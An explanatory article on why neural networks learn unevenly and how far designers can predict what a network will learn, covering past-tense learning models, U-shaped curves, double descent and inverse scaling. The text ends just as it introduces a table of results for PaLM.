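# Uneven learning in neural networks and how far designers can predict what a network will learn

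## What does a designer specify, and what does training decide?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. It might turn a photograph into a label, a verb into its past tense, or the opening of a sentence into the next word, with each input coded as a list of numbers. Engineers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start with random values and run a procedure that compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, example after example, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the difference. Research on such networks goes back to the 1940s and revived in the 1980s, when a practical method for training networks with several layers became widely known. The language models of the 2020s still learn through small adjustments to their weights.

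Performance often improves unevenly during training, even though every adjustment is small. Networks have lost skills and regained them, stalled for long stretches and then improved suddenly, or begun to handle new cases long after they had memorised their examples. This unevenness affects how much the people who build a network can know in advance about what it will do. How much they can know depends first on which parts of the network they write themselves.

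### One weight, one adjustment

The method that spread in the 1980s is backpropagation, and the standard account of it is by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Their networks consist of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and passes the total through an S-shaped function. The result goes on to the next layer. To train the network they define a loss, a single number for how far the outputs are from the targets:

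E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is an actual output, d is the desired one, and the sum runs over all output units and all examples. The procedure then works out, for each weight w, the slope of the loss, ∂E/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone rose a little. Every weight takes a small step downhill:

Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

In gradient descent, the constant ε sets the size of each step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes efficiently, starting at the output layer and working backwards.

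The smallest possible case is one unit with one weight and no S-shaped function, so the output is the weight times the input. If the weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the target is 3, the output is 1 and the loss is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2. The slope is the error times the input, (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. It is negative, so a larger weight would lower the loss. With ε at 0.1, the weight changes by −0.1 × (−4) = +0.4, to 0.9. The same input now gives 1.8, and the loss falls to 0.72. Further updates on the same example reduce it to 0.26 and then 0.09 as the weight approaches 1.5, where the output would equal the target.

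A learning curve plots performance or error against the amount of training. The curve of those losses against the number of updates drops steeply and then flattens. It is non-linear in that it is not a straight line, although the unit that produced it is linear. In the separate technical sense, a non-linear unit, such as those of Rumelhart and colleagues, is one whose output is not proportional to its input. Linear units can also produce uneven curves. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, classify the 1986 past-tense network as a linear model, and its performance on irregular verbs fell and then rose again.

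A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network has learned more than those examples, because it could have stored the answers. Researchers hold back some examples as test data and measure performance on those. Performing correctly on examples that were not in the training data is called generalisation. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, such as that Colin has an aunt Margaret. After 1,500 passes through the 100 facts, the network answered the other four correctly, which is encouraging, though four is a very small test.

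### Three programs for the English past tense

English verbs are a convenient way to compare writing a program with training one. Most form the past tense with a regular ending, but a minority, such as go, sing and throw, do not.

One option is a fixed rule, which the programmer writes out in full and experience does not change. Mooney and Califf give an example in *Induction of First-Order Decision Lists* that amounts to four instructions for forming the past tense, tried in order. The program replaces a final "eep" with "ept"; otherwise it replaces a final "y" with "ied"; otherwise it adds "d" to a verb ending in "e"; otherwise it adds "ed". A programmer can put a list of exceptions, such as "arise" and "arose", before these rules. Without running the program, a reader can see that it will correctly turn "sleep" into "slept" but will also turn "peep" into "pept" and "delay" into "delaied".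 It will keep making these errors, however many verbs it processes, unless somebody edits it.

A heuristic is a rule that often works but carries no guarantee, and it may be abandoned when it fails. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Heuristic* describes a rule-of-thumb procedure that saves time but does not guarantee the best solution, or any solution. The mathematician George Pólya called heuristic reasoning "provisional and plausible only" in a 1945 passage that *On Problem Solving XVII* (2023) reproduces.

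"Add ed" is a reasonable heuristic of this sort, and Mooney and Califf built a program, FOIDL, that starts from it and revises. Given pairs of verbs and past tenses, FOIDL first finds that adding "ed" accounts for many of them and keeps that as the default. It then looks for a rule to cover the failures, such as adding "d" after "e", and places it above the default so that it applies first. Some new rules give wrong answers for verbs that the default had right. Changing "y" to "ied", for example, gives the wrong past tense for "delay", so FOIDL returns such verbs to the set of failures and looks for another rule to cover them. It memorises individual verbs that fit no pattern, an average of 38 when it trained on 500 examples.

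The programmers wrote the search procedure and a tool for splitting words into beginnings and endings. The rules came from the examples, and they remain readable. One list that FOIDL produced from 250 verbs has seven rules, one of which adds "med" to a verb that begins with "s" and ends with "m". That rule works for "slam" but would turn "seem" into "seemmed". Anyone who reads the list can spot the accidental rule and delete it.

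The network that Kirov and Cotterell trained has no such list. They took 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, written as sequences of sounds, and randomly assigned 80% to training, 10% to development and 10% to testing. Their code defines one sub-network that reads a verb sound by sound and another that produces a past tense the same way. Nothing in the code specifies the "ed" ending or its three pronunciations (as in "sacked", "sagged" and "patted"). After 100 passes through the training verbs, the network got 99.9% of the regular ones and 97.6% of the irregular ones right. On unseen verbs, it got 98.9% of regulars and 28.6% of irregulars right.

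That last figure is not as bad as it looks. The sound of "throw" doesn't indicate that its past tense is "threw", and a person who met the verb for the first time would probably also try "throwed", as the network did. The network did get "slung" from "sling", presumably because "fling" and "cling" were among its training verbs. A few mistakes were stranger, such as "drooled" for "drawl" and "thun" for "thin". Nobody could have predicted "drooled" by reading the code, which is the same before and after training. The code specifies the arithmetic, but the result for "drawl" also depends on the weights, which can be inspected only as a mass of unlabelled numbers. Kirov and Cotterell call the internal computations opaque, and could not tell whether the network handled regular and irregular verbs by separate routes.

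FOIDL and the network both learn from examples. In FOIDL, a new example may add a line that a person can read and dispute, whereas in the network it slightly changes a great many weights at once, including weights that other verbs depend on. Legibility doesn't determine which method works better. FOIDL beat the neural networks of its day on this task, but by 2018, according to Kirov and Cotterell, even the best rule-learning systems often trailed networks by more than 10% in accuracy on unseen words.

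### What the designer of a network writes

A recent program makes the division of labour unusually easy to see. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a complete language model, training included, in a single file. Julio, in *Demystifying AI*, puts it at about 200 lines. It learns to produce plausible first names, and its author made these choices:

- The architecture is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a single layer and room for at most 16 characters.
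- The data are a list of names in shuffled order.
- The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next character, averaged over a name. It would be zero if every correct character had a probability of 1.
- The optimiser, the recipe that turns slopes into weight changes, is a widely used one called Adam. Its step size starts at 0.01 and shrinks steadily towards zero.
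- The stopping point comes after 1,000 updates, with one name for each.

This list doesn't include the roughly 4,200 weights. The file only has an instruction to fill them with small random numbers, which the training loop then changes 1,000 times. No line in the file specifies which letters tend to follow which in a name. The loss starts at about 3.3, the value for assigning equal probability to each of 27 symbols (the alphabet plus an end-of-name marker). By Julio's account, training lowers it to 2.37, and whatever the program has learned about names by then is in the weights.

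The designer's choices still matter a great deal, but they work indirectly. One user of microgpt reported that the same architecture, trained on emoji instead of letters, produced little stories in emoji. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that the task does not specify what the hidden units, which lie between input and output, should represent, so the learning procedure has to determine it. In their family-tree network, they chose six units to encode each person. The weights after training showed that one unit mainly separated the English family from the Italian one, another tracked the person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. None of this was explicit in the input, which used a separate unit for each person. They could see this in the weights because the network was tiny and because they had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each change to make the result easier to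 interpret.

In a sense, the designer does fix the trained weights. Microgpt sets its random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices, to 42. *Training variance and performance evaluation of neural networks in speech* (2016) explains that training is generally deterministic given the starting weights and the order of the data, and the state of the random-number generator usually decides both. The same code with the same seed should therefore produce the same weights. In practice the designer learns what those weights are by running the program, which is one reason people have long argued over whether programs can surprise their authors. The outcome is also very sensitive to the starting weights. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites findings that changing a single bit of them is enough to lead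 training to a very different solution.

### How well, when, and what

A designer who asks what a network will learn may be asking how well it will perform overall, when during training it will acquire a particular ability, or what it will output for a particular input. People often confuse these questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained Kirov and Cotterell's past-tense network ten times on each of two lists of verbs, changing only the random seed between runs on the same list. The network's accuracy on its training verbs was highly predictable. On the larger list, of 4,253 verbs, it averaged 99.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points.

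Overall performance on new data also seems fairly stable across seeds, at least in image recognition. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) describes 500 runs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and concludes that the seed alone could account for a gap of half a percentage point in accuracy. Even that gap may overstate the real differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares many CIFAR-10 runs on two separate halves of the test data. A run that did well on one half was hardly more likely than any other to do well on the other, so the best seeds' advantage was mostly specific to one set of test pictures.

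Timing is harder to predict. In the runs of Corkery and colleagues, the networks learned regular verbs very quickly and irregular ones slowly, and had learned both after 60 to 80 passes through the data. After ten passes they got only 6.5% of the irregular verbs right. An overall score would barely show this, because only 218 of the 4,253 verbs were irregular. A network with every regular verb correct and 6.5% of the irregular ones would still score 95%. Timing also varies between runs. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which sets out a standard way to time how fast computer systems train networks, reports that runs identical except for their seeds needed different numbers of passes to reach the same quality. For one network, which learned to play Go, the number varied considerably even when the seed stayed the same. The paper lists the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers among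 the general causes of variation, so training on real machines is not always deterministic.

Corkery and colleagues tried their networks on invented verbs such as "murn", for which one network gave "murned" a probability of 0.86 and "murnt" 0.14. They compared such probabilities with how often people had produced each form in an earlier experiment. For regular forms, the correlation ranged from 0.15 in one run to 0.56 in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The runs nearly always agreed on the most probable answer, usually the regular past tense, but the second most probable form was seldom the same from one network to the next. This hardly matters to someone who uses only the top answer, but it matters a good deal when a program picks its output at random in proportion to the probabilities, as microgpt does with each letter, because less probable forms then appear some of the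 time. Networks would then behave differently despite having almost the same accuracy.

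## Why can a network lose a skill and then regain it?

Many children who are learning English say "went" correctly for a while, then start to say "goed" as well, though nobody teaches them to, and eventually settle on "went" again. Psychologists call the error overregularization because the child applies the regular pattern (add "ed") to an exception. The term is unrelated to regularization, a way of keeping a network's weights small. As the child gets older, accuracy on irregular verbs starts high, dips and then recovers, a pattern psychologists call U-shaped learning.

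For a long time the usual explanation was that the child had discovered a rule. In an experiment Berko published in 1958, children who accepted "rick" as the word for an action tended to produce "ricked" as its past tense, which they could not have memorised. According to the rule explanation, a child first stores "went" as a separate item, then finds the rule and applies it too widely, and finally learns where it doesn't hold.

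Rumelhart and McClelland offered a different account in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). They trained a network on verbs without writing the rule into it, and it went through much the same sequence. Whether such a network contains a rule in some hidden form is a separate question. The argument that followed lasted decades and often confused the claim that a network can produce a U-shaped curve with the claim that children produce theirs in the same way. Networks clearly can produce such curves, but it is much less clear that they do so in the way children do.

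### The rule of 78

Rumelhart and McClelland explained the effect with a network small enough to check by hand. It has eight input units, eight output units and a weight from every input to every output, with no hidden units in between. Each unit is either on or off. To decide whether an output unit comes on, the program adds up the weights from the inputs that are on and converts the total into a probability:

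p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total/15))

If three inputs are on and each has a weight of +15, the total is 45 and the output unit comes on about 95% of the time. If the weights are −15 instead, it comes on about 5% of the time.

The learning procedure is simpler than backpropagation. After each example, the program compares every output unit with its target and leaves the weights to correct units unchanged. If a unit is off but should be on, the program adds 1 to the weight from each active input. If it is on but should be off, the program subtracts 1 from those weights.

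The rule of 78 is a made-up regularity that represents the regular past tense. Every input pattern has one active unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The correct output keeps the first two units and switches 7 and 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8 and 3-5-8 becomes 3-5-7. One of the 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible patterns, 1-4-7, is an exception that stays the same and represents an irregular verb like "go".

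Training begins with just two pairs, the regular 2-5-8 (which becomes 2-5-7) and the exception. All 18 patterns follow. The network's response to the exception changes as follows:

| Training so far | Response to 1-4-7 |
|---|---|
| 20 exposures to the two pairs | Each output unit is right close to 90% of the time |
| 10 exposures to all 18 patterns | Worse than before; the network now applies the rule and favours 8 over 7 |
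| 40 exposures to all 18 | Units 7 and 8 are still wrong more than half the time |
| 500 exposures to all 18 | Right nearly all of the time |

The network's early success requires little learning. Both of the opening pairs have 7 in the output and neither has 8, so the network can do well by switching on unit 7 whatever the input.

Other patterns contradict the exception. Input 7 is active in nine of the 18 patterns, and eight of those nine follow the rule, which requires output 7 to be off and output 8 to be on. In a single pass through the data, as many as eight patterns can push the weight from input 7 to output 7 down, while only the exception can push it up.

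The network regains the skill because the training procedure changes weights only after an error. Once the network gets the regular patterns right, they no longer change the weights. It still gets the exception wrong, so training continues to adjust the weights for that pattern, and it can also use the weights from inputs 1 and 4. A solution does exist. Suppose output 7 has weights of +5 from inputs 1 and 4, −5 from inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6, −8 from input 7 and +20 from input 8. The exception 1-4-7 then gives 5 + 5 − 8 = +2, which favours switching the unit on. Its neighbours 1-5-7 and 2-4-7 both give −8, which favours off, and every pattern with an 8 gives at least +10. Larger weights in the same proportions would make these responses reliable.

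The actual network found an arrangement of this kind. It began to accommodate the exception only when it was making very few mistakes on the 17 regular patterns. The connections from inputs 1 and 4 then became strongly positive to output 7 and strongly negative to output 8. Several other weights had to shift to keep performance from getting worse on patterns such as 1-5-7.

The weights that produced 1-4-7 when the network had one other pair to learn could not produce it when there were 17 others, so it would be misleading to think of the exception as a stored item that the rule temporarily hides. Rumelhart and McClelland point out that what a network learns in one situation does not necessarily carry over to another. They also admit that they set up the task in a way that made the exception hard to learn.

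### The full past-tense model

The model trained on real verbs works the same way on a larger scale, with 460 input units connected to 460 output units by 211,600 weights. The program cuts each verb into overlapping chunks of three sounds, so that "came" becomes (start)-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-(end). English would need more than 42,000 units if each chunk had its own, so each unit instead stands for a combination of features, such as a vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air. Many words share such a combination, so what the network learns from one verb carries over to others that sound like it.

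Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten passes on only the ten most frequent verbs, of which eight were irregular (among them come, go and give) and two were regular (look and live). They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 passes. They reasoned that children can learn the past tense only of verbs whose present tense they have largely mastered, and that children's vocabularies start with a few very common verbs and later grow very quickly.

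They compared the strength of several possible answers, which for "give" were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". Over the first ten passes, the strength of the correct form of the frequent irregular verbs rose to above 0.5, while the two regularised forms together fell from about 0.2 to 0.1. When the new verbs were added on pass 11, the correct form weakened rapidly and the regularised forms overtook it, staying ahead until about pass 30. The correct form then led again and slowly gained strength until training ended. The frequent regular verbs showed no such dip.

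Rumelhart and McClelland had a method that let the model assemble its own answer from sounds, but they estimated that using it throughout training would have taken more than three years of computer time. They therefore supplied candidate answers in advance and used the slower method only for a final test on 86 less common verbs that the network had not been trained on.

Some of the model's behaviour matched children's without being designed to. Preschool children regularise verbs like "blow" and "see" most often and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least often, and the model's order was similar, especially early in the second phase. Children also tend to say "goed" before they say "wented", and the model's "wented"-type errors likewise grew relative to its "goed"-type errors as training went on. Rumelhart and McClelland explained the order of the verbs by how idiosyncratic each group is. "Felt"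 still ends in a "t" sound, like many regular past tenses, whereas "blew" changes the vowel and adds nothing.

### Pinker and Prince's objection

Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with a long, detailed attack, *On Language and Connectionism*. They praised the model for being explicit enough to test, but argued that the dip came from the experimenters' choice of training data rather than from the learning procedure. Performance starts to fall exactly when the experimenters add the 410 verbs, which raises the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%. If they had instead started with mostly regular verbs and then added many irregular ones, the model would presumably have regularised first and become accurate later. Pinker and Prince wrote that the right changes in the mixture could produce just about any shape of curve.

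This matters only if children's vocabularies change in the same way. Pinker and Prince counted the verbs in speech samples from three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, whom the psychologist Roger Brown had followed through five stages of development. The share of regular verbs stayed close to 50% throughout and did not rise before the children began to overregularize. Nor did a spurt in vocabulary always come first. The adults Eve heard used irregular verbs about three times as often as regular ones, because the common verbs are mostly irregular. By contrast, the model received "go" and "went" only ten times before the regular verbs were introduced, and then received hundreds of regular verbs 190 times each.

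The evidence from plurals is even clearer. Only four of the 25 most frequent concrete nouns that can take a plural have an irregular one, so irregular plurals never dominate a child's vocabulary. Yet Adam said "feet" nine times, starting at two years and four months, before he said "foots" at three years and nine months. Sarah said "feet" 18 times before her first "foots". A sudden influx of regular words after a mostly irregular start therefore cannot explain why they said "foots" after they had been saying "feet".

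This seems to me the most damaging part of the paper, but it is narrower than it may appear. 

It shows that the 1986 training schedule was a poor model of a child's experience, but not that a network needs such a schedule to lose a skill and then regain it.

The other criticisms concern what the model can represent and how well it performs after training. Cutting words into three-sound chunks loses information. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight) yield the same set of chunks. The scheme also makes some unnatural patterns easy to learn. The network could learn to form the past tense by reversing the verb ("pit" becoming "tip") as easily as it could learn to leave verbs unchanged, yet no known language forms the past tense by reversal. And because everything the network learns is tied to particular sounds, it cannot represent a verb stem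 independently of its sounds, so it cannot learn simply to add an ending to any stem.

That last weakness shows in the test on new verbs, 72 of which were regular. For six of these, including "jump" and "soak", no answer was strong enough to count. For others, the model produced odd forms such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". Pinker and Prince judged the model seriously wrong on 20 of the 72, or 28%. Rumelhart and McClelland had interpreted the same output more favorably, noting that the correct form was among the strong answers for 60 of the verbs. Even by that count, an adult speaker would do far better, and the model had by then trained on its regular verbs at least 190 times.

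Pinker and Prince also denied that the model's successes were evidence for networks in particular. They sketched a program that generates explicit rules, strengthens each one whenever a verb fits it, and lets the rules compete to produce an answer. Such a program would also favour common patterns and alternate between "goed" and "went" while learning. Much of the model's resemblance to children could therefore come from competition and sensitivity to frequency, which a system of rules can have too.

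### Dips without a sudden change of vocabulary

If the changing vocabulary alone caused the dip, the dip should vanish when the vocabulary stays the same. *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*, a 1991 paper by Plunkett, describes simulations that he ran with Virginia Marchman to test this. Their network had 20 input units, 20 hidden units and 20 output units, and learned by backpropagation. Instead of English, they used an artificial language of 500 three-sound verbs, all present from the start. To form the past tense, some verbs took a suffix, some changed their vowel, some stayed the same, and a few took a form unrelated to the stem, like "went" for "go".

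The network still overgeneralised. In many runs it regularised some of the arbitrary verbs, making errors like "goed", and later got them right. Because the vocabulary had not changed, Plunkett attributes the errors to competition within the network, which had to adjust its weights to fit the dominant pattern and then accommodate the rest.

The network learned arbitrary verbs well only if there were few of them and it met each one more than 20 times in each pass through the data. English meets this condition fairly well, since its most irregular verbs are few and very common. When a large class of irregular verbs was repeated many times, the network did worse on regular verbs. It also made different kinds of errors, sometimes changing the vowels of regular verbs and giving some verbs both a vowel change and a suffix.

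In their first set of simulations, Plunkett and Marchman assigned verbs to classes almost at random, and no run reached adult-like competence in all the classes at once. They then repeated the experiment with clues to a verb's class like those in English. One clue was that every verb with an unchanged past tense ended in a "t" or "d" sound, as "hit" does, although some regular verbs did too. Performance generally improved and the errors became more orderly, but there were still temporary lapses. The networks got some unchanging verbs right, then inflected them like regular or vowel-changing verbs, and later got them right again.

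This answers the objection that a dip requires a sudden change in the data, but it is a weaker answer to the one that networks cannot master the past tense. Jackson, Constandse and Cottrell, who later took up the work, noted that the 1991 network showed U-shaped effects but never completely mastered the task.

In a second reply, *From rote learning to system building* (1993), Plunkett and Marchman accepted that vocabularies grow but enlarged the training set gradually rather than in a jump. They tested the network on familiar and new verbs during training. At first it learned more or less by rote, producing correct past tenses that did not extend to new verbs. Later it treated verbs systematically and became prone to errors on irregular ones. The timing of this change depended on how many regular and irregular verbs the training set contained. A single mechanism could thus go through a change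 that many people had taken as a sign of two mechanisms. However, the growing training set still helped cause the change, so these simulations separate the effects of data and learning less cleanly than simulations with a fixed vocabulary.

### A dip in a curve-fitting problem

Verbs are an awkward material for this question, because sound, frequency and the history of English all affect the outcome at once. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, dispensed with language altogether. The network's task is to learn a curve: it receives a number x between 0 and 1 and has to produce another number. The regular part of the curve is a sine wave, and the exceptions are a stretch where the wave sits 0.8 too high:

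f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.8 if x is between 0.55 and 0.70

f(x) = sin(2πx) otherwise

Sabatelli trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units for 1,200 passes over 256 points, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. About 15% of the points were exceptions, which stayed in the training data throughout.

In this set-up, both the regular answer and the correct answer are known at every point. The offset is the network's output minus the sine wave, averaged over the middle of the exceptional stretch. It is 0 if the network gives the regular answer for the exceptions and 0.8 if it gives the correct one. Early in training the offset reached about 0.65, then fell to about 0.43 before rising towards 0.8. Meanwhile, the error on regular points kept falling. As the network got worse at the exceptions, its output moved towards the regular answer, like a child who says "goed" instead of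 "went".

The dip was deeper when exceptions were rarer. When exceptions made up 2.5% of the training points, or about six of 256, the offset climbed above 0.5 and then dropped by about 0.5. At 40%, the dip almost disappeared. This fits the rule of 78, where eight regular patterns had more influence on a shared weight than a single exception.

But rarity cannot be the only cause. Sabatelli tried three other regular curves with the same exceptional stretch and the same 0.8 shift. Two of them produced a dip, and in one of those the offset fell from 0.768 to 0.412. The third, a cubic with a faster wave added, produced a drop of only 0.005. Knowing how many exceptions there are and how far they lie from the rule is therefore not yet enough to predict whether the network will lose them.

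Sabatelli leaves open which properties of a problem cause the dip, but the formulas suggest a candidate. A network that has learned only the average target outputs about 0.12 for every input. The sine wave averages about −0.70 in the stretch where the offset is measured, so this flat output has an offset of about 0.82, which happens to be almost exactly right for the exceptions. As the output bends towards the sine wave, the offset shrinks, and it recovers only when the network fits the exceptions themselves. For the curve that showed no dip, the regular values in the same stretch average about +0.48. A flat output of 0.12 would lie below them, on the opposite side from the exceptions, so the network would have no early accuracy on the exceptions to lose.

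If this explanation is correct, some of the apparent early learning of the exceptions is only a crude first approximation that happens to fit them. A similar coincidence helped the rule-of-78 network when both of its opening pairs had 7 in the output. The error on the exceptions fell by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 before it rose, but a move from a random starting output to the average could also explain that. Shifting the exceptions down by 0.8 instead of up would test the idea. The flat output would then be on the wrong side, and the dip in error should vanish.

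The experiment shows that a network can get worse at a task even when its training data does not change. It is weaker evidence about children, who do not learn "went" by averaging. Sabatelli does not claim that they do, and suggests that a comparison with other cases of non-monotonic learning in networks may be more promising. One such case is double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and falls again.

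### How closely do networks resemble children?

A network and a child can both dip and recover yet differ in how often they make mistakes, so a U-shaped curve is a rather loose standard for comparing them. *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, 1992) reports that nearly all of the children whose development it traced went through an initial period without any overregularization, which supports the U shape. But the errors were infrequent throughout, typically under 10% of a child's attempts at irregular past tenses, so even in the middle of the dip a child says "went" far more often than "goed".

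The 1986 model's performance on irregular verbs dipped much more than children's does. From about pass 11 to pass 30, its regularised forms of the frequent irregular verbs were together stronger than the correct ones. Rumelhart and McClelland treated these strengths only as a rough guide to how often each answer would occur, so the comparison is inexact. Even so, favouring "goed" over "went" is very different from saying "goed" now and then, as children do.

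Some evidence also suggests that children's early correct forms have a different origin from the network's. In one stage of Brown's recordings, Adam said "fell down" ten times without once saying "fall" or "falling". Pinker and Prince concluded that he could not have been deriving "fell" from "fall", which is the only way the network can produce it. Sarah used "broke" and "made" for a long time while she used no past tense of "take", so her irregular verbs did not seem to influence one another as similar verbs do in a network. In a study by Kuczaj, age was the best predictor of children's success with irregular verbs, while their success with regular verbs was more closely related to the length of their sentences. One would expect this if irregular forms depended on how many times a child had heard them and regular forms on the child's grammatical development.

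These observations support some separation between memorised forms and the regular pattern, but they do not prove that children have two distinct mechanisms. Pinker and Prince thought the change probably begins when a child realises that "go" and "went" are forms of the same verb. The network does not have to learn this connection, because the experimenter gives it the two forms as a pair. A network that had to discover the pairs might show a different learning curve.

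In a later letter, Pinker and Prince stressed that they had never said such networks could not learn the past tense in principle. They were asking how people learn it. McClelland and Patterson kept defending the connectionist view that a single network can handle both regular and irregular verbs.

Several old criticisms no longer apply to newer networks. Kirov and Cotterell's network processes the sounds of a verb in order, so it does not confuse words like "albal" and "albalbal". It scored nearly perfectly on unseen regular verbs, far better than the 1986 model, though it learned from several thousand verbs rather than 420. During training, it also switched between correct and regularised forms of individual irregular verbs. But high accuracy at the end of training is not evidence that a network learned as a child does, and children are not known for errors like this network's "drooled".

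Corkery and colleagues found that results on invented verbs varied widely between random seeds, which is another reason for caution. With the same code and verbs, a researcher could report either a respectable match with human behaviour or a failure, depending on the seed. Rumelhart and McClelland based their comparison with children on a single long run.

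## Can more training or a larger network make performance worse first?

The past-tense networks lost irregular verbs and regained them as training went on. Researchers have found similar reversals in other curves, but the horizontal axis is not always training time. In double descent it is usually the number of weights, so each point on the test error curve comes from a separate network. In inverse scaling it is the amount of computation used to train a language model, and larger models do worse than smaller ones at certain tasks. The axis is again training time in experiments where a network gains the ability to learn from examples in its input and later loses it.

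### Why error peaks when a network can barely fit its data

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) reports that as a model gains weights, or adjustable numbers, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak, then falls again, typically to below its earlier minimum. The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough weights to fit every training example. Before the threshold, the curve follows the trade-off described in statistics textbooks, in which a model with too few weights misses real patterns and one with too many also fits the accidents of its training examples. The second fall matches the observation that large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data.

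One experiment trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture has ten target outputs, one per digit, which makes 40,000 numbers to fit. As expected, the threshold was at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units.

A made-up problem shows why the peak occurs there. Suppose the quantity to predict is always 1, and there are two training examples. The first has a target of 1, but a measurement error makes the second target 1.1. The model predicts a weighted sum of its inputs. Its possible inputs are a constant 1, a measurement x (0 in the first example and 0.1 in the second) and a marker that is 1 for the second example and 0 for every other case. If several sets of weights fit equally well, the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. It must then make a prediction for a new case with x = 2.

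| Inputs in use | Weights | Prediction for the new case | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Constant and x | 1 and 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Constant, x and marker | 1, 0.01 and 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

With two weights, only one setting fits both examples, and it fits the measurement error as if it were a real effect of x. The target and x both rise by 0.1 between the examples, so the slope is 1, which makes the prediction at x = 2 badly wrong. With three weights, infinitely many settings fit both examples. The setting with the smallest weights fits nearly all of the measurement error with the marker's weight, and the marker has no influence on new cases.

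Label noise (wrong answers in the training data) raises the peak for the same reason. If the second target were exactly 1, the two-weight model would make no error. Every 0.1 of noise in that target adds 2 to the two-weight model's error on the new case, but only 0.02 to the three-weight model's.

Belkin and colleagues saw something similar when they fitted curves to ten points. A model with 40 randomly chosen hidden units and one with 4,000 both fitted the points, but the larger model's curve was smoother. Its weights were also smaller overall, measuring about 159 compared with 695 for the smaller model, after adjusting for the number of weights. In linear models, gradient descent can find the solution with the smallest weights even when the training objective doesn't reward small weights. It is less certain whether this fully explains double descent in deep networks. Nakkiran, Kaplun and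 colleagues call the mechanism there an open question in *Deep Double Descent* (2019).

Nakkiran and colleagues added label noise by giving some training pictures random wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, showed a peak near the threshold with added noise but only a flat stretch without it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, a peak appeared even without added noise. Noise also moved the peak towards larger networks, since labels that follow no pattern are harder to fit. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports the same two effects with 10% and 20% noise. Its smaller networks had a peak on CIFAR-10 even without added noise, possibly because some of the original labels are wrong.

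How much data a network can fit depends on how it is trained as well as how many weights it has. Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure can reach almost zero error. Longer training raises this number, so a single network can pass through a peak in test error as it trains. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of large networks fell, rose around the time they could fit nearly all their training data, and fell again. Medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the data by the end of training, got worse without recovering, so it was better to stop them early. Small networks kept improving. Rising test error is therefore a poor guide to whether more training will help, unless the designer also knows how close the network is to fitting its data.

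Extra data can also make performance worse by bringing a network closer to the limit of what it can fit. Some German-to-English translation networks, for example, did worse after training on 18,000 samples than on 4,000.

A designer can estimate roughly where the peak will be. Belkin and colleagues estimate the number of weights at the peak by multiplying the number of examples by the number of outputs. For ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in a thousand categories, that is about a billion weights. Many ImageNet networks of the time were smaller than that, so the textbook curve still described them. The height and width of the peak are harder to predict, and it may not appear at all. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes the effect as occurring without early stopping or regularization.

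Double descent also occurs outside neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in a linear model, and Belkin and colleagues found it in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It does not overturn the textbook trade-off either. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures how complex a network's predictions are on new examples and finds that larger networks do not necessarily make more complex ones. Error may therefore still follow the textbook curve as complexity increases, even though it does not as size increases. A larger network does not always generalise better, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

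### Language models that do worse as they grow

Language models' loss falls fairly regularly as developers add computation, but lower loss on ordinary text does not guarantee better performance on every task. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes, all in the lowest prize class, partly because many entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in practice. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

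In one task, a model must choose whether "dog" or "pigeon" is what a beagle is *not* a type of. Small models answered such questions roughly at random. Larger ones more often wrongly chose "dog", apparently because they had learned the connection between beagles and dogs but missed the "not". Answering the question without the negation is a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. A model that can do neither task should score about 50%, and one that can do only the distractor should score less. If a still larger model can handle the negation, its score should rise again.

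*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, a Google language model, on the 11 tasks. Its largest version used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, still got worse on four, and improved throughout on one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tasks.

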